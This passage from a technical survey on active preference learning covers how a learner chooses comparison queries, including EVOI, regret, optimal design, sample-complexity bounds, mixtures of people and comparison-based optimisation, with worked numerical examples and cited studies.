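For trajectories, one earlier method seeks the largest expected change in the robot's beliefs, and another seeks trajectories that differ as much as possible. With two options, the projected questions had a higher EVOI than those from either method, and their lead was larger in the settings with unequal rewards. A question that singles out the candidate with the valuable rocks yields only 0.47 bits when there are 10 candidates, compared with 1 bit for an even split, but its answer matters more for what the robot should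 do.

The lead shrank as the number of options grew. With 10 candidates and eight options, almost any sensible question separates most of the candidates, and it is hard to find eight short trajectories from one state that work as well as eight policies. In a driving task with five types of driver and two options, the projected trajectories did as well as the policies. The belief-change method did worse there but caught up with more options.

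Zhang and colleagues also tried asking several questions in a row. Their method was still best for a few questions, but halving the list of candidates works well once the robot can ask about log₂ n questions, where n is the number of candidates. For 10 candidates that is three or four questions, so their method's advantage applies to a robot that can interrupt its operator only once or twice. All the operators were simulated, and the robot knew exactly how the operators compared trajectories.

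### Very large sets of items

An online shop may have millions of items, and a million items form about 500 billion pairs. Vendrov and colleagues avoid scoring every pair by letting item attributes vary continuously. The learner represents its posterior with samples, calculates how EVOI changes with each attribute, and adjusts the attributes to increase it. It then replaces each resulting imaginary item with the nearest real one. A penalty during the search can keep the imaginary items close to real ones.

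Gradient ascent needs a smooth model of how people answer, such as the logistic model. If the sampled people never made mistakes, a tiny change in an item would usually not change anyone's choice, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere.

This loses both parts of the greedy guarantee. The search can end at a local optimum, and replacing imaginary items with the nearest real ones can lower the value of even an optimal question. But in experiments, Vendrov and colleagues found that the method performed about as well as the best methods that use only real items, and could handle much larger sets. The approach also extends to questions that mention only a few attributes of each item, which are easier to answer, especially in spoken conversation.

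### Weights that lead to the same behaviour

Another way to focus on decisions is to group the weights into equivalence regions, where all the weights in a region have the same best path. In the five-item example, the continuous weight w has four regions, one for each item that can be best. Once the learner knows that w is above 0.67, it can deliver item 4 and stop asking.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* tracks beliefs about paths for this reason. Grouping still separates near-ties, such as items 1 and 2 when w is close to 0.47, even though settling them matters little and can take many questions.

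Maximum-regret querying accounts for the size of the mistake. Wilde and colleagues look for two plausible weight vectors where the best path for one would be very bad if the other were correct, then ask the person to compare the best paths for each. In simulations, their method learned more efficiently than methods that reduce uncertainty about the weights, and its questions were easier to answer.

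In the five-item example, with regret measured as a difference rather than a ratio of costs, this rule would compare items 3 and 4. Delivering item 3 to someone with w = 1 loses 1, and delivering item 4 to someone with w = 0 loses 0.75. With noiseless answers, this pair has an EVOI of 0.119, just below the 0.124 of the best pair, items 1 and 4. Large regret is a good guide here, but it doesn't guarantee the best question, because it is calculated from the two extreme cases and doesn't account for what the learner would do after each answer.

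### Planning for the worst case

All these averages require a probability for each reward. If the learner knows only which rewards are possible, it can limit the worst outcome instead. An item's maximum regret is the most the person could lose by receiving it instead of their favourite. In the five-item example, item 5 has the lowest maximum regret, 0.5, although it is not the favourite under any possible reward.

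Viappiani and Boutilier prove the equivalence theorem for this criterion too. The set that leaves the least maximum regret when the person picks from it is also the question that leaves the least regret in the worst case. Offering items 1 and 4 cuts the maximum regret from 0.5 to 0.07, and so does asking about them. A greedy search that starts with item 5 and adds the item whose value could exceed item 5's by the most ends with items 4 and 5, which leave a maximum regret of 0.45 if offered. Query iteration again improves the greedy set, reaching items 1 and 4 in one step.

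Proving that an item is the best takes more questions than finding it. With three flats per question, simulated people received their favourite after about 25 questions on average, but the learner needed about 35 to bring the maximum regret to zero. With five flats, the numbers were about 10 and 20. The bound on regret holds only if every answer is correct, as these tests assumed.

In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) allow for limited inconsistency in the answers and plan several questions together, either as a fixed questionnaire or one at a time. One application is choosing a policy for allocating housing in Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people were homeless on a given night and 22,769 housing units had become available over the past year. Officials can compare two policies, though few could state exactly how they weigh fairness against efficiency.

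Vayanos and colleagues turn the problem of choosing a fixed questionnaire into a mixed-integer program whose size grows exponentially with the number of questions. Their adaptive method, a conservative approximation, solves a series of these programs and replans as answers arrive. On synthetic data, their methods had better worst-case results than earlier ones. The best questions depended on whether the aim was to minimise worst-case regret or maximise worst-case reward.

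That choice of aim can determine whether questions are worth asking. Suppose the set of possible reward weights is closed, bounded and convex (any mixture of two possible weight vectors is also possible). Suppose the same is true of the set of available behaviours, and that reward is linear in each. Then no series of questions can raise the worst-case reward.

Let v be the highest reward that the learner can guarantee without asking any questions. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a possible reward function under which no behaviour is worth more than v. If the person has that reward function and answers every question truthfully, the learner can never rule it out, so it can't guarantee more than v however many questions it asks.

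For example, one policy might be worth w and another 1 − w, where w can be anything from 0 to 1. A robot that flips a fair coin between them guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. If it asks which policy the person prefers, w could still be 0.5 after either answer, so the guarantee stays at 0.5. A robot that only maximizes this guarantee therefore has no reason to ask, even though someone with w = 0.9 would then get 0.5 instead of 0.9.

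Both kinds of mixture matter. If the robot can't flip a coin, it guarantees 0 without asking and 0.5 with the question. If w can only be 0 or 1, the question raises the guarantee from 0.5 to 1. Robots can usually randomise between policies, but a finite list of candidate rewards, like the one in the rock-collecting task, excludes mixtures of rewards.

The result doesn't apply to regret. In the same example, the coin flip has a maximum regret of 0.5, because a person with w = 1 could have had a reward of 1. After one truthful answer, the robot uses the policy the person prefers, and the maximum regret is zero.

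## Linear rewards: a single best fit and the number of answers needed

Every score for choosing a question depends on an estimate of the reward from the answers so far. With a linear reward and the logistic model, a learner can compute that estimate without getting stuck at a local optimum. The remaining difficulty is collecting enough answers to make the estimate accurate.

### Why the fit has one hill

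Suppose a person compares the same two drives ten times and picks A seven times. The drives differ by 1 in one feature and are otherwise identical, so the person picks A with probability σ(w) = 1/(1 + exp(−w)), where w is the weight on that feature. The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together, is

7 log σ(w) + 3 log(1 − σ(w))

It peaks where σ(w) = 0.7, at w = 0.85, and falls away on both sides.

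The log-likelihood has the same shape with any number of features and comparisons. Each answer adds a term log σ(u), where u is the reward difference in favour of the option the person picked. The slope of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), which shrinks as u grows, so log σ(u) is concave in u. Since u is linear in the weights, each term is also concave in the weights. The sum of these terms is then concave too, so every local optimum of the fit is global.

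The guarantee also holds when the person picks from more than two options or ranks them all, but it fails for a more realistic model that allows for slips. If the person presses the wrong button 5% of the time whatever the drives are, the log-probability of an answer levels off at log 0.05 when u is very negative. The curve is then flat on the left and rises in the middle, so it isn't concave.

A Bayesian learner adds the logarithm of the prior to the log-likelihood. If the prior is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave, the posterior is too, and it has no separate peaks for a sampler to miss. A normal prior is log-concave, and so is a uniform prior over weight vectors of length at most one. A prior over vectors of length exactly one is not, because the average of two different such vectors has length less than one.

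A global optimum may not be unique, or even exist. If the person never compares drives of different speeds, every weight on speed fits equally well. If all ten answers in the example had been A, the log-likelihood would keep rising as w grew, without ever peaking. A small penalty on the squared length of the weight vector gives a unique, finite optimum in both cases.

When the reward is a neural network, the likelihood no longer has a single hill. For example, suppose a person likes fast drives and the network has one unit, with reward max(0, v × speed). At v = −1, the network gives every drive a reward of 0 and every answer a probability of one half. Small changes to v don't change this, so the search has no slope to follow, although v = 1 would explain the answers much better.

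Zhao and Jun avoid this problem when learning rewards for language-model responses. They keep the language model fixed, use its internal representation of each response as the features, and train only a linear reward on those features. This makes the fit concave, but the reward can only be a weighted sum of the fixed model's features.

### From the estimate to the behaviour

A good estimate of the reward leads to good behaviour by a short argument. Suppose the estimated reward R̂ gets the difference between any two behaviours right to within ε. Let b be the best behaviour under the true reward R, and let a be the best under R̂. Then R̂(b) is at most R̂(a), so

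R(b) − R(a) ≤ R̂(b) − R̂(a) + ε ≤ ε

The person therefore loses at most ε. If the planner gets stuck at a behaviour that scores lower under R̂ than the best one, the bound grows by the difference.

With a linear reward, the error in the estimated reward difference between two drives is at most the length of the error in the weights times the length of the feature difference ψ. In the example with the hurried and cautious drivers, ψ is (5, −5), which has length 7.1. If the estimated weight vector is off by a length of 0.1, the learner misjudges the reward difference between those drives by at most 0.71.

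This bound is often pessimistic, because the loss depends only on the comparison between a and b, while ε has to cover every pair. But the learner doesn't know b in advance, so it needs to be accurate on every behaviour the planner could choose, including behaviours unlike any the person has compared.

### How much one answer tells

The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely a set of answers determines the weights:

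F = Σ p(1 − p) ψψᵀ

The sum runs over the comparisons the person has answered, and p is the probability of picking A in each. The matrix ψψᵀ contains the product of every two entries of ψ, so it shows which combination of weights the comparison tests. F also measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves downwards, and sharper curvature determines the location of the peak more precisely.

For a comparison with feature difference z, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is roughly √(zᵀF⁻¹z). Suppose a person answers 100 comparisons that each test one weight with ψ = 1. If they have no preference, p(1 − p) is 0.25, F is 25 and the standard error is 0.2. If the true reward difference is 5, the person almost always answers A, F is 0.66 and the standard error is 1.2.

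| Reward difference | Better option picked | p(1 − p) | Answers needed to match one answer to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5,500 |

Nearly certain answers carry little information about the size of a preference, because a person would almost always give the same answer whether the difference was 5 or 6. Bounds for the logistic model often replace p(1 − p) with its smallest value over all comparisons, written κ. The number of answers needed under such a bound includes a factor of 1/κ, which grows exponentially with the largest reward difference. This factor is 4 if all rewards are equal, about 150 if they differ by up to 5, and about 22,000 if they differ by up to 10.

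### Choosing the comparisons in advance

Experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to take. Suppose a pool contains 999 comparisons that differ only in speed and one that differs only in distance. A learner that draws 1,000 questions at random asks about distance about once. A learner that splits its 1,000 questions evenly between speed and distance asks about distance 500 times.

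A design assigns each comparison a share of the questions, and the shares add up to 1. Let V be the sum of ψψᵀ over the pool, weighted by these shares, with the factor p(1 − p) left out for now. A G-optimal design minimises the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z, which shrinks the worst error. A D-optimal design maximises the logarithm of the determinant of V, which shrinks the volume of uncertainty about the weights.

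Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same designs achieve both aims. The log-determinant is concave in the shares, and its slope with respect to comparison z's share is zᵀV⁻¹z. The average of these slopes, weighted by the shares, always equals d, the number of features, so the largest slope is at least d. At the optimum, no slope can exceed this average, because shifting questions to a comparison with an above-average slope would raise the log-determinant. The largest slope is therefore d, its lowest possible value.

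So the search for a design has no inferior local optima either, unlike the search for a single query among continuous motions. At least one optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different comparisons, however large the pool. In the example with speed and distance, the even split gives a worst value of 2, while choosing questions at random gives 1,000.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to questions where a person ranks K answers. Its method, Dope, computes the shares before anyone has answered, then draws questions at random in those proportions. Because p(1 − p) depends on the unknown weights, Dope uses a lower bound on it instead. The paper assumes that the weight vector and each answer's feature vector have length at most one. The rewards of two answers then differ by at most 2, so p(1 − p) is at least about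 0.105, and for pairs the approximation loses at most a factor of 2.4.

After n questions, the squared errors in the reward differences within any one list add up to at most a constant times

K⁶ (d² + d log(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many questions. By the argument in the previous subsection but one, the square root of this bound also limits what a person loses if the system picks the answer in a list with the highest estimated reward.

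Mukherjee and colleagues also bound the expected number of misordered pairs. A pair whose true rewards differ by Δ contributes at most exp(−Δ²n/(CK⁴d) + d), where C is an unspecified constant. This bound is uninformative until n exceeds CK⁴d²/Δ². For pairwise questions (K = 2) with 36 features and a reward difference of 0.5, that threshold is about 83,000 questions times C.

In experiments, Dope needed far fewer answers. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference data, with 36 features, it misordered as few pairs after 300 answers as its closest rival did after 1,000. On 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, with five candidate responses each and 100 features, it needed 150 answers to match its closest rival's result after 500. A choice model fitted to the real data generated the rankings, so the model assumption held exactly. Mukherjee and colleagues believe that Dope is near-optimal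 but prove no matching lower bound. They also tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit for pairs.

### When near-ties decide the cost

Zhao and Jun find a benefit from adapting because they have a different aim, to predict the preferred response in every pair. A design that only reduces errors ignores how large each preference is. If the learner estimates one reward difference as 2 ± 1.5 and another as 0.1 ± 0.3, the first has the larger error but its sign is already clear, so further questions should go to the second.

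Suppose the learner divides n questions among the pairs according to shares λ. Let F(λ) be the information matrix per question. The standard error for pair z is then √(zᵀF(λ)⁻¹z / n), and it must be smaller than the true reward difference |w·z| to settle the sign. The hardest pair determines how large n has to be, so the best allocation solves

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of [ zᵀF(λ)⁻¹z / (w·z)² ]

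For example, take 36 pairs that each test a different feature. The rewards differ by 1 in 35 of them and by 0.1 in the last, which is a near-tie. Each of the 35 clear pairs adds 5.1 to ρ* and the near-tie adds 401, so ρ* is about 579. A learner that asks about all pairs equally often must ask about each one 401 times, or about 14,400 times in total. The true number of answers is larger by constant and logarithmic factors, but the ratio of 25 shows how much a learner can save by asking about the near-tie more often than the other pairs.

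The learner doesn't know w, so Zhao and Jun's algorithm approximates the best allocation in rounds. A warm-up that follows a G-optimal design gives a first estimate of w. Each round after that has a target precision, which starts at 1 and halves each round. The algorithm uses the latest estimate to compute a design that reaches this precision on all undecided pairs, collects the answers and fits the weights again. It then removes every pair whose estimated difference exceeds the target, and stops when no undecided pairs are left.

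The algorithm then asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits the final reward to the new answers. This is necessary because the confidence bound in the proof assumes that the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers used for the fit. Repeating the questions doubles the number of answers after the warm-up.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of answers is at most a constant times

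L × (ℓρ* + ℓρ₀ + dG/κ)

plus a smaller term for rounding the shares to whole questions. Here ℓ is the number of rounds, which grows with the logarithm of 1 over the smallest reward difference, and L is a logarithm that depends on the number of pairs, ℓ and 1/δ. G is 64(d ln 6 + ln((2 + m)/δ)), where m is the number of different comparisons asked. The last term in the brackets covers the warm-up, and ρ₀, which is 3G times the smallest achievable worst value of zᵀF⁻¹z, keeps the estimate accurate enough for the confidence bound to apply.

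Zhao and Jun present this as the first bound for active preference learning that depends on how difficult the particular problem is. Earlier bounds cover the worst case and typically shrink like d/√n regardless of how close the preferences are. But the other two terms can be very large. On one of the paper's test problems, with 100 pairs and 15 features, the warm-up formula gives about six million answers for δ = 0.05. If all the reward differences were equal, they would have to be below about 0.012 for ρ* to exceed ρ₀.

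An exact tie makes ρ* infinite, and the algorithm may then never stop. A designer who cares only about the chosen response can avoid this by stopping early. Once the target precision is ε/2, every undecided pair has a true reward difference of at most ε with high probability. If the pool contains every pair of responses to a prompt, a wrongly chosen response then has a true reward at most ε below that of the best response.

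### What no algorithm can avoid

Zhao and Jun's lower bound applies to any algorithm that orders all pairs correctly with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem. To be that reliable, the learner must gather enough evidence against every reward that would reverse at least one pair. The evidence that one answer provides is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different the answer probabilities are under the true reward and the alternative. The expected number of answers is at least ln(1/(2.4δ)) times

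T = min over λ of max over w′ of [ 1 / (average divergence between w and w′ under λ) ]

where w′ ranges over the rewards that get some pair wrong. With a single pair, the hardest alternative to rule out is a person who flips a coin. For δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,700 answers if the rewards differ by 0.1, but only 19 if they differ by 1.

In the current revision of their paper, Zhao and Jun prove that ρ* is at most T/(8κ). The main term of their upper bound is therefore close to the lower bound when answers are uncertain, apart from logarithmic factors. The ratio ρ*/T is at most 0.64 if no two rewards differ by more than 1, at most 19 for differences of up to 5, and at most about 2,750 for differences of up to 10.

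The gap for nearly certain answers seems to come mostly from the upper bound. For one pair with a difference of 10, ρ* is 220 while T is 1.4. A few unanimous answers would be enough to show which option the person prefers, but ρ* also reflects the answers needed to estimate the size of the preference.

### A simpler greedy rule

Zhao and Jun also propose a greedy rule that needs neither a design nor a value for κ. It scores each pair by taking the half-width of the confidence interval for the reward difference and subtracting the absolute value of the estimated difference. The learner asks about the pair with the highest score. In the earlier example, 2 ± 1.5 scores −0.5 and 0.1 ± 0.3 scores 0.2, so the learner asks about the second pair.

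The guarantee for this rule covers only a special case. If each of d pairs tests its own feature, all but one have a reward difference of 1, and the last has a difference of ε, the rule needs about d + 1/ε² answers. A rule based only on the width needs about d/ε². Both figures leave out logarithmic factors. The analysis also uses confidence intervals derived for questions fixed in advance, but the greedy rule chooses each question based on earlier answers. The greedy rule also skips pairs it has already settled, even if asking about one would help settle an undecided pair, while the design-based algorithm can return to them.

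In the main experiment, Zhao and Jun trained linear rewards on real human labels from Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses. The learner requested labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other methods. D-optimal design did well early on but levelled off. Uncertainty sampling, a common method that chooses the pair with the smallest estimated difference, started slowly and caught up later. This fits the greedy score, which combines the criteria those two methods use.

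A second test used the learned reward to choose responses rather than predict preferences. For each of 1,000 new prompts, the learned reward was used to pick one of eight responses from another language model, and two larger reward models scored the choice. The greedy rule did better on average than all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. No people judged the responses.

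The design-based algorithm was tested only in a simulation with 60 clear pairs and 40 near-ties. After about 10,000 answers, and again after about 20,000, it had reached a confident verdict on more pairs than any other method. Uncertainty sampling did worst because it kept choosing near-ties that all tested much the same combination of weights. The theorem doesn't cover the tested version of the design-based algorithm, because it used only 75 warm-up answers and fitted the reward to all the answers it had collected, without repeating any questions. The simulation also counted confident verdicts without checking whether they were right.

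All these results assume a fixed pool of pairs, whereas in language-model training the changing policy may supply the responses.

### Answers from several people

The objective also no longer has a single peak when the answers come from people who want different things. Myers and colleagues give the example of a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The shelf for fruit is full, another holds cooked meals, and the third has room but holds toys. People disagree about the best choice, and one reward fitted to all their answers may suit nobody. Myers and colleagues instead fit M weight vectors and the share of answers that each accounts for, without knowing who gave which answer.

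When the answers come from two people, swapping their weights and shares doesn't change the probability of any answer. The log-likelihood therefore usually has two equally high peaks with lower values between them, as information gain does for a query and its swapped version. These two peaks describe the same mixture, but a search can also stop at a lower peak, whose mixture fits the answers less well.

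Even a perfect search can fail if half the answers come from people with weights w and half from people with the opposite weights, −w. The opposite weights cancel out, so each drive in a pair is chosen half the time. People who don't care about any feature and choose by coin flip would produce the same even split, so no number of pairwise comparisons could tell the two populations apart.

Rankings can distinguish two opposed groups from people answering at random. Suppose three drives have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for one group and −2, 0 and 2 for the other. If everyone ranked the drives at random, each of the six possible orders would appear 17% of the time. With the two opposed groups, each group's favoured order appears 38% of the time.

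Building on an earlier theorem about ranking a fixed list of items, Myers and colleagues show that rankings of K options are enough to identify M people if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets round down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Six options are enough for two people, eight for up to six people and ten for up to 24, though fewer might also be enough. "Identify" here means that different mixtures produce different ranking probabilities, ignoring differences in how the people are labelled or in a constant added to someone's reward. There can be exceptions, but randomly drawn weights would almost never hit one. The result also assumes unlimited rankings and does not give the number of answers needed for a given accuracy.

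With a linear reward, pairwise answers can sometimes reveal a mixture. Suppose half the people care only about speed and half only about distance. When they compare two drives that differ only in speed, those who care about distance choose at random, so the faster drive never gets more than 75% of the votes, however large the difference in speed. If everyone had the same reward and cared about speed, the faster drive's share would approach 100% as that difference grew.

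### When the reward has the wrong form

A concave fit still has a global optimum when no linear reward describes the person, but the choice of questions then affects what the learner concludes as well as how quickly it gets there. Suppose someone's ideal speed is 5 metres per second, but the learner assumes that reward rises or falls steadily with speed. If all the questions compare 2 with 4, the learner will conclude that faster is better, and if they all compare 6 with 8, it will conclude that slower is better. Both fits are globally optimal for the answers they are based on, and more answers of the same kind only make the learner more confident.

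Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, show how the form of the reward can limit accuracy. They simulate assistive robots, such as exoskeletons that help people walk. The learner doesn't know how a control setting will affect a particular person, or how that person weighs outcomes such as effort. It learns these two things by trying a new setting and asking whether the person prefers it to the previous one.

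They compared random trials, information gain and a new rule called Boundary Lookahead. The new rule computes how each possible result of a trial would change both models, then picks the trial expected to leave the least information left to gain about a set of undecided comparisons. Random trials needed 958 queries to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%, information gain needed 563 and Boundary Lookahead needed 413. These figures come from average learning curves for 30 simulated people with eight outcomes each. At the two minutes per query that Park and Collins assume, even 413 queries would take nearly 14 hours.

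Most of those queries were needed because the test deliberately included many pairs with small reward differences, down to 0.02. On pairs that differed by at least 0.08, Boundary Lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 queries.

Those runs used a Gaussian process, a flexible kernel-based model for smooth rewards. When Park and Collins used a linear reward with the same querying rule, the error levelled off above 10%, while the Gaussian process kept improving. The comparison favoured the Gaussian process, because the simulated people had nonlinear rewards drawn from the same family as that model. But the Gaussian process also worked well for three other families of simulated people, with average errors between 6.4% and 7.7% after 1,000 queries.

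Leaving out an outcome that the person cared about raised the error sharply, while adding irrelevant outcomes raised it only modestly. Park and Collins therefore suggest keeping any outcome that is moderately likely to matter. The learner needs more answers for each extra feature, as the bounds in d would suggest, but more answers can't make up for a missing feature.

Learning preferences more accurately didn't always lead to better behaviour. When every control setting was available, Boundary Lookahead and information gain led to about equally good final settings after 1,000 queries. Boundary Lookahead did better when Park and Collins restricted half of the controls and chose the best remaining setting under the learned reward, without asking the simulated people any more questions.

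## Improving a behaviour by comparing it with alternatives

A learner that only has to find one good behaviour can keep the best one found so far, ask the person to compare it with an alternative, and keep whichever the person prefers. It doesn't need a reward that is accurate for every pair of behaviours. A behaviour might be a list of d controller gains, which the person judges by watching the robot drive.

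A local optimum does more harm in a search over behaviours than in the search for a question, because the person ends up with the inferior behaviour. Restarting it also requires more answers from the person, while restarting the other search takes only computing time.

### Stopping on the lower hill

Suppose the earlier curve with two hills gives the reward for a single setting between 0 and 10, with straight lines joining these points:

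| Position | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

A learner that starts at position 1 and proposes challengers one unit to either side stops at position 2, because positions 1 and 3 both lose to it. Smaller steps don't help, because every position less than 4 units from position 2 has a lower reward, and only a challenger beyond position 6 wins.

If the learner draws challengers at random from the whole line, 40% of them beat position 2, and the chance that ten in a row fail is only 0.6%. But suppose a behaviour has six settings, and a challenger wins only if every setting falls within a range that covers 40% of its values. Then about one random challenger in 244 wins.

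Mistaken answers can also carry the search across the valley. Under the logistic model, the person prefers position 3 to position 2 in 34% of comparisons. If each challenger lies one unit to the right, there is about a 4% chance that three such mistakes in a row will take the search to the bottom of the valley. From there it can climb the higher hill. This resembles simulated annealing, but the learner doesn't control how often the mistakes happen. If all the rewards were ten times as large, the probability of the same three mistakes would be about two in a billion.

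### Comparisons instead of gradients

The gradient is made up of the slope of the reward with respect to each setting, and it points in the direction in which the reward rises fastest. A single comparison shows only which of two behaviours has the higher reward, but several comparisons together can reveal that direction.

For example, suppose the reward rises by 3 per unit of the first setting and by 1 per unit of the second. The learner asks the person to choose between raising the second setting by a small amount and raising the first by a fraction t of that amount. The person prefers to raise the first setting if 3t is more than 1, so their choice switches at t = 1/3. The learner can locate the switch by repeatedly halving the range of possible values of t. The switch point shows that the reward rises three times as fast with the first setting as with the second, which gives the direction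 of steepest ascent.

*Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an algorithm by Tao and colleagues that finds this direction to within an error of ε, using a number of comparisons proportional to d log(1/ε).

If the person never makes mistakes, the learner can't work out from their comparisons how steep the slope is, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 would leave all their answers the same. The learner therefore can't tell from the answers whether it is close to a peak, and has to find a good step length by comparing points along the line.

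When a person answers the same question inconsistently, the proportion of each answer can be used to estimate the difference in reward between the options. If the person's choices have logistic noise and they pick one option 60% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But estimating that percentage means asking the same question repeatedly, and it takes many answers because neighbouring points have nearly equal rewards.

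### Rewards with a single hill

A concave reward has no inferior hill on which the search could stop. Let b be a better behaviour than a. At a fraction t of the way from a to b, a concave reward R is at least

(1 − t) R(a) + t R(b),

which is more than R(a). So however small the step towards b, the challenger wins. The two-hill line isn't concave: halfway between positions 2 and 8, the reward would have to be at least 5, but it is 1.

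This concavity is in the settings of the behaviour, and a linear reward doesn't guarantee it. A linear reward is easy to fit because of a different concavity, in the reward weights.

The learner must also propose alternatives in the right directions. Wang and colleagues point out that the Nelder-Mead method, a widely used search that moves a small cluster of points by comparing them, can stop short of the optimum even on a smooth concave reward.

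For a person who makes no mistakes, Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, give a method with a guaranteed number of comparisons. They minimise a convex cost, which is the same problem as maximising a concave reward. Each step searches along the estimated gradient direction and then over a two-dimensional plane. Let L be a limit on how quickly the gradient changes, D a limit on the distance from the starting point to an optimum, and A = LD²/ε. The method gets within ε of the best reward after at most a constant times

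√A × [d log(2dA) + log²(2A)]

comparisons, for A of at least 1. A well-known method that can measure exact rewards needs about d√A measurements. Having only comparisons therefore costs no more than logarithmic factors.

*Continuum-armed Bandit Optimization with Batch Pairwise Comparison Oracles* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows for noisy answers. Its method estimates the slope in each setting by repeatedly comparing the current point with one where that setting is slightly higher and one where it is slightly lower, then takes a step uphill. The number of repetitions grows by a constant factor with each step, because slopes get smaller near the peak and take more answers to measure. The distance between the compared points shrinks with the fourth root of the number of repetitions, so it halves when the repetitions increase sixteenfold.

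The guarantee requires a strongly concave reward, which curves downwards at a rate of at least σ in every direction. No second derivative may exceed M in size, and the best point must lie inside the allowed region and not on its edge. The cumulative regret over T comparisons, counting both options in each, is then of order

d² + d√T

with high probability, leaving out logarithmic factors and constants. For large T, the average shortfall per comparison is proportional to d/√T, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. If the learner recommends the average of all the settings it tried, concavity ensures that this recommendation is at least as good as those settings were on average. An earlier lower bound shows that no method can improve on √T growth.

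The constants are too large for planning a session. The factor multiplying d√T includes 64√2 × M⁵/σ⁴, which is about 91 for M = σ = 1 and about 2,900 for M = 2 and σ = 1. With six settings and a constant of 91, guaranteeing an average shortfall of 0.1 per option takes about seven million comparisons, even without the factor for noise, which under the logistic model grows as answers become more certain.

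Chang and colleagues simulated the method on concave functions of two and three variables. The method had lower average regret than their other method, which allows for several local maxima. The simulated feedback was a noisy measurement of the reward difference, which contains more information than a person's choice.

### Rewards with several hills

Without concavity, the usual guarantee is that a method reaches a near-stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero (its length is at most ε). Wang and colleagues compare two such methods. The earlier three-point method picks a random direction, compares the current point with one step forwards and one step back, and keeps the best of the three. It needs about d/ε² comparisons if the reward's gradient changes smoothly. Their new method needs about d²/ε^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, but also requires the curvature to change smoothly.

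The new method estimates the curvature from how the direction of steepest ascent changes between nearby points, and uses it to choose better steps. This estimate takes many comparisons when there are many settings. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new method needs fewer comparisons only if ε is below 1/d², where d is the number of settings. For ten settings, that threshold is 0.01.

In the proof, each step raises the reward by at least an amount proportional to ε^1.5 as long as the gradient is longer than ε. The total rise can't exceed the gap between the starting reward and the best one, so the search must eventually visit a near-stationary point. The theorem guarantees this with a probability of at least two thirds.

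The learner can't identify a near-stationary point, because comparisons don't show how large the gradient is. Wang and colleagues suggest returning the best point visited, but this doesn't guarantee that the returned point is near-stationary.

Even an identified stationary point could be a poor one. If the corners of the two-hill line were rounded, the lower peak, the valley floor and the higher peak would all be stationary, so a search that stopped at position 2 would still meet the guarantee. In some problems, such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix, stationary points that also pass a test on their curvature are global optima. This does not hold for a car that can pass an obstacle on either side, because the best path on the worse side can pass the same test.

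Both of these bounds assume answers without mistakes. Wang and colleagues leave their extension to the Bradley-Terry model as an open question.

### A model that suggests distant challengers

To leave a local optimum for a better one, the learner has to test behaviours far from its current best, and a model fitted to earlier answers can help it choose them. *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions* (Bemporad and Piga, 2019) introduced a method that later papers call GLISp. In this method, a person compares the current best behaviour with one alternative at a time and may also answer that they are equally good.

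The model places a bump at every tested point xᵢ and adds the bumps up:

R̂(x) = Σ βᵢ φ(distance from x to xᵢ)

One possible bump is φ = 1/(1 + (c × distance)²), where c sets its width. The program chooses the heights βᵢ so that each preferred option scores higher than the other by at least a fixed margin. Because people are sometimes inconsistent, it penalises violations rather than forbidding them. It also penalises large heights. The fitting problem is convex, so it can't get stuck in a merely local optimum, although the fitted surface may have many local maxima.

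Suppose the learner has tested positions 1, 2 and 3 on the two-hill line, and position 2 has won both comparisons. With c = 1, a margin of 1 and a very small penalty on the heights, the heights for these positions are −0.37, 1.85 and −0.37. The model then gives position 2 a reward of 1.48, positions 1 and 3 a reward of 0.48, and position 8 a reward of 0.03. The reward at position 8 is low only because the learner has no data there. A learner that always tests the model's highest point would propose position 2 again and never find the higher hill.

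Bemporad and Piga therefore add a bonus for unexplored regions. They minimise a cost, and with the signs reversed, their score becomes

score(x) = R̂(x)/ΔR̂ + δ z(x), where z(x) = arctan(1 / Σ (1/distance(x, xᵢ)²))

Here ΔR̂ is the range of the model's values over the tested points. The bonus z is 0 at a tested point and approaches 1.57 far from all of them. The designer chooses the weight δ.

In the example, ΔR̂ is 1 and position 10 has a bonus of 1.52. With δ = 1, position 10 scores 1.54 and position 2 scores 1.48, so the learner tests position 10, which wins by 5 to 3 and puts the search on the higher hill. With δ = 0.9, position 10 scores only 1.39, so the learner proposes position 2 again. The search is then stuck, because comparing position 2 with itself changes nothing.

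The designer has to choose δ without knowing where the optima are. A very large value makes the learner explore everywhere and ignore the answers. A moderate value may work at first but later fail, because z shrinks as tested points fill the region, while the model's term keeps the same range.

The model can guide the search well even if it is wrong about most of the region. In an example with two settings and 25 tested points, it led the search towards the optimum, although its shape was quite unlike that of the true function. Bemporad and Piga warn that such a model may not predict the results of comparisons between points far from those already tested.

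### What GLISp-r changes

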